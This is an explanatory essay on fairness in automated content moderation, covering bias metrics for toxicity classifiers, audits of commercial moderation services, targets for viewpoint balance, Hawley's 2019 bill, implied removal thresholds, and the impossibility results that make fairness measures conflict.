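The repair barely reduced the model's accuracy. On ordinary comments its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, fell from 0.960 to 0.959. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), by a team at Facebook, counted this among the few fairness measures that had succeeded in practice and described such cases as simply better machine learning. Kamiran and Calders had proved that closing a gap in outcomes makes a perfectly accurate model less accurate. Jigsaw's model was inaccurate about these words, so correcting it made it fairer with almost no loss of accuracy.

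The method still needs somebody to list the words, and Dixon and colleagues used 51. They also distinguished a biased score from an unfair result. If a website removes every comment that scores above a threshold, high scores for comments containing "gay" silence people who use the word. But if moderators review high-scoring comments first and publish the ones they approve, the same scores could get those comments published sooner.

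Jigsaw's researchers later replaced one of their own error measures because its result also depended on how many toxic examples each group had. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, proposed several measures that do not have this flaw. Three of them are versions of AUC:

- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and acceptable comments that mention the group. A low value means the model cannot tell them apart.
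- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares acceptable comments that mention the group with toxic comments that don't. A low value warns of false positives for the group.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares toxic comments that mention the group with acceptable comments that don't. A low value warns of false negatives.

Suppose a model scores acceptable comments that mention gay people at 0.6 and toxic ones at 0.9, while it scores other acceptable comments at 0.1 and other toxic ones at 0.5. It ranks comments perfectly within each set, so AUC is 1 in both. But BPSN AUC is 0, because every acceptable comment that mentions gay people scores higher than every toxic comment that doesn't mention them. With a threshold of 0.5, a platform would remove all the acceptable comments that mention gay people, and with 0.7 it would leave up all the toxic comments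 that don't.

Borkan and colleagues compared two versions of Perspective with these measures, using a new dataset of nearly two million comments. They assumed the labels were reliable but warned that this would not always be true.

Perspective will remain active only until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which gives lower demand for a standalone tool as one reason for the closure. Researchers also used Perspective as a measuring instrument, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from its closure for research measurement infrastructure.

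### Whose abuse the systems miss

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five commercial services in 2024 with about five million queries, looking for both missed hate and wrongly flagged posts. Two of their four datasets show how much the errors depend on the kind of post. ToxiGen contains machine-written sentences that mostly express hate without slurs, along with harmless sentences about the same groups. HateXplain contains short posts written by people, with more explicit hate.

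| Service | ToxiGen: hate missed | ToxiGen: harmless posts flagged | HateXplain: hate missed | HateXplain: harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 51.9% | 7.2% | 20.0% | 44.2% |
| Google Natural Language | 35.5% | 39.1% | 4.0% | 76.8% |
| Microsoft Azure | 63.9% | 16.4% | 10.3% | 61.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 33.2% | 5.6% | 8.9% | 41.1% |
| Perspective | 75.4% | 1.2% | 20.6% | 42.3% |

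OpenAI's first figure is doubtful because the paper also reports 70.3 percent accuracy for the service on ToxiGen, which would mean that it missed about 54 percent of the hate. With either figure, all five services missed far more hate in ToxiGen than in HateXplain and flagged far fewer harmless posts.

Hartmann and colleagues attribute much of this to the services' reliance on identity words. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 sentences. When the team replaced words for majority groups with words for minorities in otherwise unchanged sentences, words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the hate score in every service, while words for Latino people often lowered it. The services were more likely to miss hate that named no group or named one in an unfamiliar way.

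Two members of the team then read about 2,000 of the errors on these two datasets. They thought 13 percent of Perspective's apparent false positives were hateful, and 7 to 12 percent of the services' apparent misses were not hateful. Some of the measured error therefore comes from disputed labels.

More recent models do far better overall, but some still treat groups differently. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four language models in September 2026 on 421 sentence templates, each filled in for seven groups. On the full test suite, all four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless cases) above 95 percent. For each hateful template, Wang and Song compared each group's error with the average error for the other six. Hy4 Preview missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often than it missed the same sentences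 about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed it 4.4 points more often. The other two models had much smaller gaps.

When Hy4 Preview missed an attack on women, it often said the sentence expressed a personal dislike or targeted one individual. In 22 of 30 such templates, it gave that kind of reason for women but cited protected status for at least one other group. A model's explanation may not reveal what produced its decision, so these reasons are better evidence of an inconsistent standard than of why the model missed the attacks. When Wang and Song added a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic, the gap for women remained, and one model began to miss attacks on immigrants, whom the definition left out.

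Hartmann and colleagues had reached a different result for women. The older systems in their audit moderated posts about women more accurately than posts about any other group. However, their datasets contained different sentences for each group. If one group's examples are harder, a service will look biased against that group even if it applies the same standard to everyone. Wang and Song's templates avoid this problem, but short artificial sentences leave out much of what makes real abuse hard to recognise.

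The same control also removed most of the apparent differences in over-flagging. Those differences had come largely from reclaimed slurs, the kind of word Chance and Chang tested. The test suite includes these slurs for only some of the seven groups, so Wang and Song left them out when comparing all seven. Chance and Chang's results suggest, however, that trouble with such words is a real weakness rather than a quirk of one test.

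*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on content about 125 groups and found systematic differences in what they treated as harmful. According to a summary from the Annenberg School for Communication, some treated a slur as harmful even in a sentence that praised the group, while others gave more weight to the overall sentiment. Researchers can also miss a group entirely, much as checks on employment data can miss mothers. *HateBench* (2025) notes that some training datasets contain no hate speech about refugees.

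### What carries over from data mining

An auditor using the method from Pisa lists the protected groups, finds them in the records, compares how often each receives a given decision, and may then repair the training data. Listing the groups is no harder in moderation, because the law still specifies them. Finding them is easy if the text mentions the group. An auditor can change "Muslims" to "Christians" and test the sentence again, whereas a lender's auditor can rarely change an applicant's race and keep the rest of the file realistic.

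Authors are much harder to sort, because their groups are seldom recorded. The dialect model fills the gap with census data, much as Ruggieri and colleagues did in their redlining example, but their guaranteed minimum does not survive the move. Suppose that 80 percent of black-aligned tweets had Black authors. A classifier marked 17.3 percent of those tweets as offensive. The formula says that at least

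0.80 + 0.173 − 1 = −0.027

of the tweets both had Black authors and received the mark, and a minimum below zero says nothing. Every marked tweet could have come from the other 20 percent of authors. Moderation systems usually flag a small share of posts, so the formula will rarely help.

Comparing rates does carry over. Across Davidson and colleagues' two sets of tweets combined, the classifier flagged about 7.3 percent as offensive, so the extended lift for black-aligned tweets is 17.3 / 7.3, or about 2.4. Restricting the comparison to tweets that contain a particular word is the same as adding an item to the context B. But as with loans, the lift shows only that the rates differ, not how many of the flagged tweets were acceptable.

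Some repairs from data mining also carry over to moderation. Adding harmless sentences about gay people to the training data works much like Kamiran and Calders's reweighing, since both weaken the link between group and label without changing any individual label. Suppression has equivalents too. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) includes "blindness" to identity words among its remedies. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) uses adversarial training, in which a second model is trained to predict the dialect and the classifier is trained to make that prediction harder. Blindness is less suited to moderation than to lending, because a moderator has to recognise an attack on women, whereas a lender can ignore an applicant's sex. A stereotype that is hateful about one group may also be meaningless about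 another.

Changing the labels does not have the same effect in moderation as in hiring. Massaging a hiring record does not change who was qualified. In moderation, workers' judgements about which tweets are offensive are the only standard for calling a classifier wrong, and those judgements changed when Sap and colleagues gave workers information about dialect. The 46.3 percent false positive rate relied on the original labels, which Sap and colleagues considered biased. If new annotators judged more of the flagged tweets inoffensive, the classifier's false positive rate would probably rise, even though its decisions stayed the same.

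The choice of annotator can have a similar effect. Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, told two language models to label hate speech as if they were members of the targeted group or outsiders. With simple instructions, the models generally caught more hate when acting as members and were better at recognising harmless sentences when acting as outsiders. The experiment shows how much a model's labels depend on the viewpoint it is assigned, but it is weaker evidence of how real members of those groups would judge.

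### How far to trust an inferred dialect

All the dialect figures above depend on a label that a program inferred from the words of the tweets. This label may be unreliable, and its errors may not be random. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the dialect model may use some of the same words that their classifiers associate with abuse. If so, this overlap would make the measured gap larger than the true difference between Black and white authors.

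Sap and colleagues partly answer this with tweets from 4,132 people who had stated their race in a survey. The first classifier's estimated rate of offensive tweets was 20.0 percent for African American authors and 13.5 percent for white authors. In a different collection, where tweets were grouped by inferred dialect, the rates were 38.7 and 18.5 percent. The gap was therefore smaller with stated race, at a ratio of about 1.5 compared with 2.1, but it was still present. Inferred dialect had a correlation of only 0.21 with stated race, so it is a poor guide to any one person's race.

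The survey can't show whether the extra flags were mistakes, because nobody had labelled those tweets for offence. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and said that testing this assumption would take a deep understanding of each community's norms. Their experiment with workers is better evidence of error, because the tweets stayed the same and only the information given about them changed.

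Auditors can use inferred dialect to identify classifiers that need a closer look, preferably with posts from authors who state their own race and annotators who know the dialect. But it is too weak a basis for deciding what happens to an individual post. If a platform used a higher threshold for posts that looked like African American English, it would also protect people who imitate the dialect to mock Black users, and it would not help Black users who write in standard English.

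## The case for balanced outcomes across viewpoints

Annotators' ideas about dialect affect which tweets they call offensive, and their politics could too. Binns and colleagues point out that a comment one person finds abusive may look to another like ordinary partisan disagreement. If most of the people who define hate speech or misinformation for a platform share a political leaning, their definition may be biased in that direction. Measuring a classifier's accuracy against that definition cannot reveal the bias, because the labels already contain it. People who want balanced outcomes therefore ask platforms to check directly how much each side loses to moderation.

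Suppose two political sides write 100 posts each, and 20 posts on each side contain an equally harsh insult. The policy team has listed side A's insults as hateful but never thought of side B's that way. A classifier that follows the policy perfectly removes 20 posts from side A and none from side B. It makes no errors under the policy for either side, so it satisfies separation. Only the difference in removal rates, 20 percent versus zero, is a sign that something needs explaining.

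A fair policy would produce the same gap if side A had written 20 insults and side B none, so the gap alone doesn't show what caused it. Advocates of balance can admit this and still ask the platform to justify the gap between viewpoints, just as the law on indirect discrimination requires a justification for gaps that disadvantage protected groups.

### Lawmakers, platform critics and media scholars

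The clearest legal demand for balanced outcomes is the *Ending Support for Internet Censorship Act* (2019), a bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Congress. Section 230, an American law, shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. Under the bill, a large platform would have kept this shield only if the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) certified that its moderation was politically unbiased. A platform counted as large if it had more than 30 million monthly users in the United States, 300 million worldwide, or $500 million in yearly revenue.

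The bill counted moderation as biased if the platform designed it to harm a party, candidate or viewpoint, which resembles direct discrimination. It also counted moderation that "disproportionately restricts or promotes access" to their information, which resembles indirect discrimination. A platform could defend a disproportionate restriction as necessary for business if no alternative was less disproportionate and the platform did not intend to discriminate. American employers accused of indirect discrimination can offer much the same defence. But a worker who sues an employer must first show that a disparity exists, whereas the bill required platforms to prove their neutrality in advance, by "clear and convincing evidence", and to reapply every two years.

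The bill had one sponsor and never became law, according to LegiScan, a service that tracks legislation. MediaPost's *FTC Mulls Crackdown On YouTube Content Moderation* (2026) later reported, in August, that even without the bill the FTC was considering a lawsuit over YouTube's removal of users' videos.

Some critics of platforms reach a similar position by looking at how moderation works in practice. WhatsApp cannot search encrypted messages for false stories, so it relies partly on user reports, and fact-checkers often start with the most reported stories. *Chasm in Hegemony* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2021) points out that a party with more members can therefore get more of the false stories against it debunked and removed. The paper's Indian data contained 62,920 members of political chat groups who leaned towards the ruling party and 21,625 who leaned against it. Even if every debunked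 story were false, the smaller side could still be left with more lies about it in circulation. An audit of the removed stories would miss this imbalance because finding it requires looking at the stories left up or the effect on each side.

The idea of balancing viewpoints is much older than automated moderation. Media pluralism is the principle that a country's media should carry many independent voices, and governments have long used it to justify rules on ownership and broadcasting. Gibbons (2015) quotes a definition that calls for "opinions and representations which reflect the citizens of the State". Karppinen, in *Journalism, Pluralism and Diversity*, describes a widely shared ideal that journalism should both reflect the different interests and values in society and give access to the widest possible range of voices. These aims can conflict. An opinion held by 2 percent of citizens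 would get one article in fifty in a newspaper that reflects society, but might get many more in one that aims for the widest range.

*Exposure diversity as a new cultural policy objective in the digital age* criticises older policies for concentrating almost exclusively on the diversity of supply, such as the number of outlets and owners. Supply is rarely the problem on a platform with millions of posts. A post can remain available and still reach hardly anyone, so researchers have turned to measuring the mix of content that people see.

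### Three demands

People who call for balance may be asking for any of three things.

Viewpoint fairness may mean that no moderation decision depends on viewpoint. This standard concerns how the platform decides, and an auditor can test it by changing the political side of a post while keeping everything else the same. A 2021 bill in the U.S. Congress took this approach, describing the major platforms as common carriers, meaning businesses that must serve everyone, and calling for access "free from public or private censorship of religious and political speech". A ban on slurs can pass this test even if one side uses far more slurs and has far more posts removed.

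They may instead want each viewpoint to lose the same share of its posts. This is the independence criterion, with viewpoints as the groups. The platform in the earlier example could satisfy it by deleting 20 posts from side B at random, but its decisions would then depend on viewpoint.

Advocates of balanced outcomes may instead want the discussion that remains after moderation to match a target mix of viewpoints, which the system should produce or preserve. A platform could pursue this by removing posts, promoting some, or demoting others.

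A short calculation connects equal losses with target distributions. Let p be a viewpoint's share of posts before moderation, r_v the share of its posts that the platform removes, and r the share of all posts removed. The viewpoint's share afterwards is

q = p × (1 − r_v) / (1 − r).

If every viewpoint loses the same share, r_v equals r and each q equals its p, so the starting mix stays the same. Unequal losses always change it. Requiring equal losses is therefore the same as choosing the starting mix as the target distribution. Any other target requires the platform to remove different shares from different viewpoints.

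Hawley's bill banned intentional bias and included a check for disproportionate effects, but it did not require platforms to reach a particular mix of viewpoints. It also did not specify a baseline for judging whether a restriction was disproportionate.

### One discussion and three targets

The simplest measure of how far a discussion is from its target is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each viewpoint's actual and target shares. It equals the share of comments that would have to switch viewpoint for the discussion to match its target.

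In a hypothetical discussion with three viewpoints, A has 60 percent of the comments before moderation, B has 30 percent and C has 10 percent. After moderation, they have 66, 27 and 7 percent. The distance from the starting mix is (6 + 3 + 3) / 2 = 6 percentage points, or 0.06. The table also includes two other possible targets, which are the split in the population (45/45/10, according to a survey) and equal thirds.

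| Target | A | B | C | Distance before moderation | Distance after moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting mix | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 | 0.06 |
| Population | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Equal thirds | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.27 | 0.33 |

Using the same comments, a critic whose target is equal thirds can report an imbalance more than five times as large as a critic whose target is the starting mix. Moderation did not cause most of the larger figure, because the discussion was already 0.27 away from equal thirds before the platform removed anything.

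Here moderation increased all three distances, but it can also move the mix away from one target and closer to the others. Suppose the platform had ended up with 54, 34 and 12 percent. That mix is also 0.06 from the starting mix, so a critic who wants equal losses would be just as dissatisfied. But it is 0.11 from the population split and 0.21 from equal thirds, so by those standards moderation improved the discussion.

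The shares also don't show how much the platform removed. Suppose there were 1,000 comments at first. If 900 remain, A lost 6 of its 600 comments (1 percent), B lost 57 of 300 (19 percent) and C lost 37 of 100 (37 percent). If only 800 remain, the same final shares mean losses of 12, 28 and 44 percent. An auditor should therefore ask for removal rates as well as the distance.

Reaching a target by removal alone can mean deleting a large share of comments, whether or not they broke a rule. To turn the original 1,000 comments into a 45/45/10 split, the platform would have to delete 300 of A's comments and 33 of C's. For equal thirds, it would have to delete 700. Hardly anyone who wants balance would accept this, so targets other than the starting mix make more sense for recommending posts than for removing them. A news app, for example, has to choose a few articles for its front page whatever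 mix it aims for.

### Where the targets come from

Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, derived several targets for news recommendation from theories of democracy. In a participatory theory, citizens should take an active part in politics, and the news should reflect the opinions that exist in society, with more room for the common ones. In a deliberative theory, citizens should weigh opposing arguments, so each opinion should get equal room. A critical theory focuses on people whom society ignores, so the rarer an opinion is, the more room it should get. In a liberal theory, readers should largely be free to follow their own interests, and there is no target for the mix of opinions.

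Vrijenhoek and colleagues consider none of these theories better than the others and leave the choice to each media company. They measure the distance from the target with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up p × log(p / q) over all opinions, where p is the target share and q is the share that a reader saw. The divergence is zero when the two mixes match, but it grows without limit as q approaches zero for an opinion in the target, so they adjust it to avoid dividing by zero. In practice, the participatory target is the mix of opinions in the pool of available articles, which stands in for society unless the platform has better information about what citizens think.

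Vrijenhoek and colleagues also measure opinions separately from the people who hold them. One metric compares how often the recommendations mention people from minority groups with how often they mention everyone else, relative to the available articles. They adapted its formula from work on whether a system recommended loans from protected and unprotected regions equally often. Their metrics therefore cover both balance among opinions and protection of minorities, but with different formulas, and a recommender can do well on one and badly on the other.

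Researchers have since implemented these proposals in software. *Informfully Recommenders* (2025) includes five such metrics in a framework for testing recommendation systems. According to *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025), newer versions also account for an item's position in the list, which the original metrics mostly ignored.

### Measuring balance in search results

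Few search engine users look beyond the first ten results, so a result's position matters a great deal. Draws, Tintarev and Gadiraju (2020), in *Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics*, took other researchers' measures of whether a ranking pushes a protected group down and applied them to viewpoints, treating the minority viewpoint as the protected group. Their example is a search for whether zoos should exist, in which most results support zoos.

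Their simplest metric takes the absolute difference between the share of anti-zoo results in the top i results and the share in the whole list, for every i from 1 to the length of the list. It divides each difference by log₂(i + 1), so that differences near the top count most. It then adds these up and divides the total by that of the most lopsided order possible, which gives a score from 0 to 1.

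In a list of four results, two on each side, the score is 1 if the two pro-zoo results come first. If the sides alternate, the score is still 0.65, because one side must have the top result. Longer lists can score much closer to zero. In simulations with 700 results, orderings with no built-in bias scored about 0.08 on average.

The simulations also showed that the metric is less sensitive to bias against a minority viewpoint, the bias that most worries advocates of such viewpoints, than to bias in its favour. When anti-zoo results were in the minority, the metric reached its maximum of 1 if the ranking favoured them as strongly as possible, but averaged between 0.55 and 0.85 if the ranking pushed them down just as strongly, with lower scores for smaller minorities. This is because a run of pro-zoo results at the top is not very surprising when, for example, only a quarter of the results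 oppose zoos.

Its target is the mix of views already in the list. A search engine that finds 90 pages in favour of zoos and 10 against can get a nearly perfect score by spreading the 10 evenly through the list. Draws, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results*, thought this too limited and chose a deliberative target. They sorted pages into seven stances, from strongly opposing to strongly supporting, and wanted each to make up a seventh of the results. They also wanted the stances to average out to neutral, and the reasons given for each stance to vary. These conditions are separate, since a list with only extreme pages, half for and half against, averages out to neutral but leaves out every moderate opinion.

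Researchers collected the top 50 results from two popular search engines for 15 queries on atheism, intellectual property and school uniforms, and six experts labelled the pages. Most lists leaned towards the supporting side. Neutral queries often returned results as unbalanced as those from one-sided queries. On a scale from 0 (ideal) to 1 (worst possible), the average bias in the top ten results was 0.47. Reordering each list reduced this to 0.35, and choosing freely from all the pages found on the topic reduced it to 0.29. A search engine can only rank the pages it has found, much as a moderator can only work with the comments people write.

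Social media feeds are harder to study, since each user sees a different one. Before the 2018 Italian election, Hargreaves, Agosti and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness in Online Social Network Timelines*, created six Facebook accounts that followed the same 30 political pages. Five each "liked" the pages of one political orientation, and the sixth liked none. The team compared each feed with a list, supplied by Facebook, of everything the pages had posted. Even the account that liked nothing saw some publishers more often than their output would explain, and the filtering was strongest at the top of the feed. Six accounts are too few to measure a bias for or against a party, and the team did not try to. But the experiment shows that an outsider can compare what pages post with what a feed displays, at least when the platform supplies the full list of posts.

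All of these distances ignore how similar the viewpoints are. In the example, suppose A gains 6 percentage points from either B or C. The total variation distance is 0.06 in both cases, even if B is close to A and C is its opposite. The Wasserstein distance, which *Constructing Political Coordinates* (2025) applies to political bias in news recommendations, also counts how far the shares have to move. If A, B and C lie in that order on a line, one step apart, it is 0.06 when B loses the points and 0.12 when C does. But somebody has to decide how far apart the viewpoints are.

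### Who chooses the target, and how many viewpoints there are

Most opposition to Hawley's bill concerned who would judge bias. Certification needed the votes of four of the five FTC commissioners, which led TechFreedom's *Hawley Proposes a Fairness Doctrine for the Internet* to compare the bill to the old federal rule requiring broadcasters to present opposing views on public issues. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, agreed that the platforms' moderation was "deeply flawed" but thought that having a government agency police bias would make it worse and violate the First Amendment. Not all conservatives supported the bill. *Free Enterprise Is the Best Remedy for Online Bias Concerns* (Katz, 2019), published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that private platforms have the right to exclude content and that competition is the better remedy.

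The worry has returned in a dispute about chatbots. This summer the FTC asked for comments on a policy statement about the accuracy of AI answers. According to Techdirt, a technology site that strongly opposes the policy, a former FTC lawyer sarcastically requested a quarterly "schedule of values" so that companies would know which ideologies to support.

These are good reasons not to let a government agency make the choice, but platforms can measure balance without an agency. A platform can choose its own target and publish it, as Vrijenhoek and colleagues expect of media companies. It can also report its distance from several targets and let readers decide which matters. The starting mix seems the safest default because no one has to decide which opinions deserve more room.

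However, the starting mix is not neutral. Hada, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Digital "Echo Chambers"*, studied English-language tweets about American immigration from early 2020. Most took no position, but opposition to immigration dominated among those that did. Tweets in favour of immigration regularly drew hostile replies, while tweets against it rarely met an opposing view. A platform that preserved this mix would also preserve the effects of whatever had produced it. Earlier moderation may be part of the cause. Binns and colleagues note that people may leave a platform because it censors them too readily or because it exposes them to comments they find offensive, and the starting mix excludes anyone who has already left.

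The number of viewpoints an auditor counts can also change the result. If the auditor merges A and B, the discussion goes from 90/10 to 93/7, and the distance from the starting mix falls from 0.06 to 0.03. Merging viewpoints can never increase this distance, so a platform that wants to look balanced has a reason to use broad categories. If the target is equal shares, a viewpoint's supporters have a reason to push for narrower categories. If C's supporters persuade the auditor that they hold two distinct views, the target becomes a quarter for each view, and their combined target share rises from a third to a half.

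Sorting the posts introduces further error. Hada and colleagues' program identified 74 percent of the tweets that defended immigration, and 70 percent of the tweets it put in that category belonged there. It would overcount these tweets by about 6 percent (0.74 / 0.70 ≈ 1.06). Some of this error cancels if an auditor uses the same program before and after moderation, but not if the target comes from a survey.

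### Violent positions, false ones and coordinated posting

Strict balance would seem to give every position, however violent, a share. *Sen. Hawley Has a Bill That Could Put the KKK in Your Newsfeed*, by NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, made this objection in its title. The usual reply is to limit the target to lawful opinion. Hawley's bill did so in part by letting platforms restrict speech that the First Amendment does not protect, but only if they had no less disproportionate alternative and did not intend to discriminate.

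This limit can change which viewpoint seems to have lost most. In the version of the example with 900 remaining comments, C lost 37 of its 100, the largest share of any viewpoint. Suppose all 37 were criminal threats. The lawful discussion then began with 600, 300 and 63 comments, so C lost no lawful comments, and the total distance falls from 0.06 to about 0.04. B's loss of 57 lawful comments still needs explaining, but an auditor who looked only at the original shares would have investigated C's loss instead.

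The limit works well for threats but much less well for hate speech, most of which is lawful in the United States. NetChoice's objection therefore still applies, because much of what the Ku Klux Klan says is protected speech. A platform could also exclude hateful opinions from the target, but it would need a definition of hate speech, and the case for checking outcomes began with the suspicion that the people who write such definitions favor one side.

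False claims raise the same difficulty. Draws and colleagues chose topics that science cannot settle, and warned that giving every view equal room could harm users or spread falsehoods on questions such as health, where only one answer may be correct. A platform can likewise balance opinions about whether the state should require a vaccine without balancing claims about whether the vaccine causes a disease, though many posts contain both. Someone still has to decide which questions are settled, but an advocate of balance can at least ask the platform to publish a short list of them.

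Targets based on the number of posts are also easy to manipulate. Suppose C's supporters use automated accounts to add 500 comments to the original 1,000, changing the mix from 60/30/10 to 40/20/40. If the platform deletes those 500 comments, it restores the original mix, but the distance from the new "starting mix" is 0.30. By that measure, deleting spam is five times as biased as the moderation in the original example.

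Ordinary enthusiasm can have a similar effect. In the Italian study, a few publishers posted thousands of items in eight weeks, while most posted only tens. A platform can reduce the problem by counting each author once, or by removing automated accounts before it measures the starting mix. Neither step stops real people from coordinating, which they can also do through the report button, as in Zhang and colleagues' example. A population target is much harder to inflate because it comes from a survey rather than the posts. But it requires a reliable survey on every contested question, and a global platform would have to decide which country's population to use.

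## The case for applying one rule to every viewpoint

One side may lose more posts because it broke the rule more often. On this view, a system is fair if it treats equally violating posts equally, even if the losses are unequal. Platforms usually describe their own moderation this way. When employees complained about Meta's AI systems in November, the company answered that "everyone on our platforms is subject to the same set of rules" and called claims that it enforces them by political affiliation baseless, Harrison Dupré reports.

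That promise has to be stated more exactly, because a classifier can only estimate which posts break a rule. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argued that it is often best to treat similarly risky people similarly, using the most accurate risk estimates available. Corbett-Davies was also on the Facebook team (Bakalar and colleagues) that worked out what this means for removing posts.

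### How sure a platform should be

Suppose a wrongful removal costs 1 and a missed violation costs c. If a post has probability p of breaking the rule, removing it has an expected cost of 1 − p, and leaving it up has an expected cost of c × p. Removal is the cheaper choice when

c × p > 1 − p, or p > 1 / (1 + c).

Bakalar and colleagues use spam as their example. If a platform decides that a wrongful removal is ten times as bad as a missed piece of spam, c is 0.1, and the platform should remove a post only when the probability of a violation is above 1 / 1.1, or about 0.91. If a miss were four times as bad as a wrongful removal, the threshold would be 0.2.

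The group's base rate does not appear in the formula. A side that breaks the rule more often will usually have more posts above 0.91 and lose more of them, but the same test applies to every post. Bakalar and colleagues define a system's implied threshold as the probability that a post it only just removes really breaks the rule. Their principle is that the implied threshold should be the same for every group if each kind of mistake does the same harm whichever group it affects.

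An auditor can also infer c from a system's decisions, since c = (1 − p) / p at the threshold. Suppose that, among the posts a platform only just removes, 80 percent of those from one side are real violations, but only 50 percent of those from the other side are. Then c is 0.25 for the first side and 1 for the second. The platform is acting as if a missed violation were four times as bad when it comes from the second side, and it should either defend that judgement or change its decisions.

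The value of c is a policy choice, and Meta has changed it over time. In written answers to US senators, Meta (2023) said that during the 2020 election it had automatically removed potentially violating content at lower confidence levels than usual. In January 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the filters would require much higher confidence to take content down, according to a transcript from Tech Policy Press. He called this a trade-off in which Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but wrongly remove fewer innocent people's posts, as quoted in Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid*. Either policy can be fair in this sense if the platform applies it to every side.

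### Measuring the implied threshold

The same cut-off score, applied to everyone, can represent different levels of risk for different groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel show this with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In Broward County, Florida, fewer than half of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60 percent of men with that score. A judge who detained everyone with a seven would therefore hold women to a stricter standard. A moderation score can mislead in the same way, as Jigsaw's did for comments containing the word "gay".

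Bakalar and colleagues therefore measure what they call the prevalence at the threshold. They take posts with scores close to the cut-off, find out which ones really broke the rule, and compare the groups. The plain share of violating posts in this sample would underestimate the prevalence at the threshold. Violating posts are rare, so low scores are more common than high ones, and most of the sample would come from just below the cut-off.

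Their solution is to fit a straight line that relates a post's score to whether it broke the rule. A post at distance x from the cut-off gets a weight of (1 − (x/d)³)³, where d is the largest distance included. The weight is 1 at the cut-off, about 0.67 halfway out and zero at the edge. The height of the line at the cut-off is the estimate of the implied threshold. If it differs between two groups by more than chance would explain, the system is not applying the same threshold to both.

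Equal implied thresholds can still hide unfairness if the scores ignore relevant information. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that in redlining, a bank's estimates may be right on average for every group, yet the bank still refuses reliable people because of where they live. A moderation classifier could do the same with a hashtag. If 60 percent of posts with the hashtag break the rule, a classifier that uses only the hashtag scores each of them 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, it removes them all, including the 40 percent that are acceptable. Applying one rule fairly therefore also requires assessing each post's content as accurately as the technology allows.

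### Two groups with equal error rates

Another invented example shows how this standard differs from the others. Groups A and B write 1,000 posts each. Forty of A's posts and 80 of B's break the rule. In each group, a classifier catches 75 percent of the violations and wrongly removes 2 percent of the acceptable posts.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts removed | 30 of 40 | 60 of 80 |
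| Acceptable posts removed | about 19 of 960 | about 18 of 920 |
| All removed posts | about 49 | about 78 |
| Precision | 61% | 77% |

Precision is the share of removed posts that broke the rule. The classifier satisfies separation but not independence. B's supporters can object that the platform removes 60 percent more of their posts, while A's supporters can object that 39 percent of the removals on their side are mistakes, compared with 23 percent on B's side.

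Meta publishes its precision only as an average. In the third quarter of 2025, it was above 90 percent on Facebook and above 87 percent on Instagram, according to figures quoted by Social Media Today. Such averages could hide a gap between viewpoints like the one in the example. They also depend on people who check a sample of removals and who, Meta acknowledges, sometimes make mistakes.

### Why the measures of fairness conflict

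A better choice of threshold cannot satisfy both complaints. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the four quantities involved are tied together by arithmetic. If b is the base rate and PPV is the precision, then

FPR = b / (1 − b) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

If the platform wants group A's precision to match B's 77 percent while still catching 75 percent of A's violations, the formula gives A a false positive rate of just under 1 percent, compared with 2 percent for B. Precision is then equal, but B's acceptable posts are about twice as likely to be removed. When base rates differ, a system that makes mistakes can equalise precision or both error rates, but not all three.

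Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone sets a threshold. Translated to moderation, they considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the posts in each group with a score of 0.7, for example, 70 percent break the rule.
- Balance for the negative class: acceptable posts have the same average score in both groups.
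- Balance for the positive class: violating posts have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. To see why, let x be the average score of acceptable posts and y the average score of violating ones. Calibration makes the average score of all a group's posts equal to its base rate, so (1 − b) × x + b × y = b. Unless y is 1, this can be rearranged as

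x / (1 − y) = b / (1 − b).

If both balance conditions hold, the left side is the same for both groups. The right side is 1/24 for group A and 2/23 for group B, so the equation cannot be true for both. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x is 0 and y is 1. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The result applies to human judges as well as to software.

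Both papers responded to a dispute about COMPAS. ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have been rated high risk as white defendants who did not. The company that made COMPAS replied that its high-risk ratings were about equally precise for both groups. In Chouldechova's data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended, so equal precision made some difference in error rates unavoidable.

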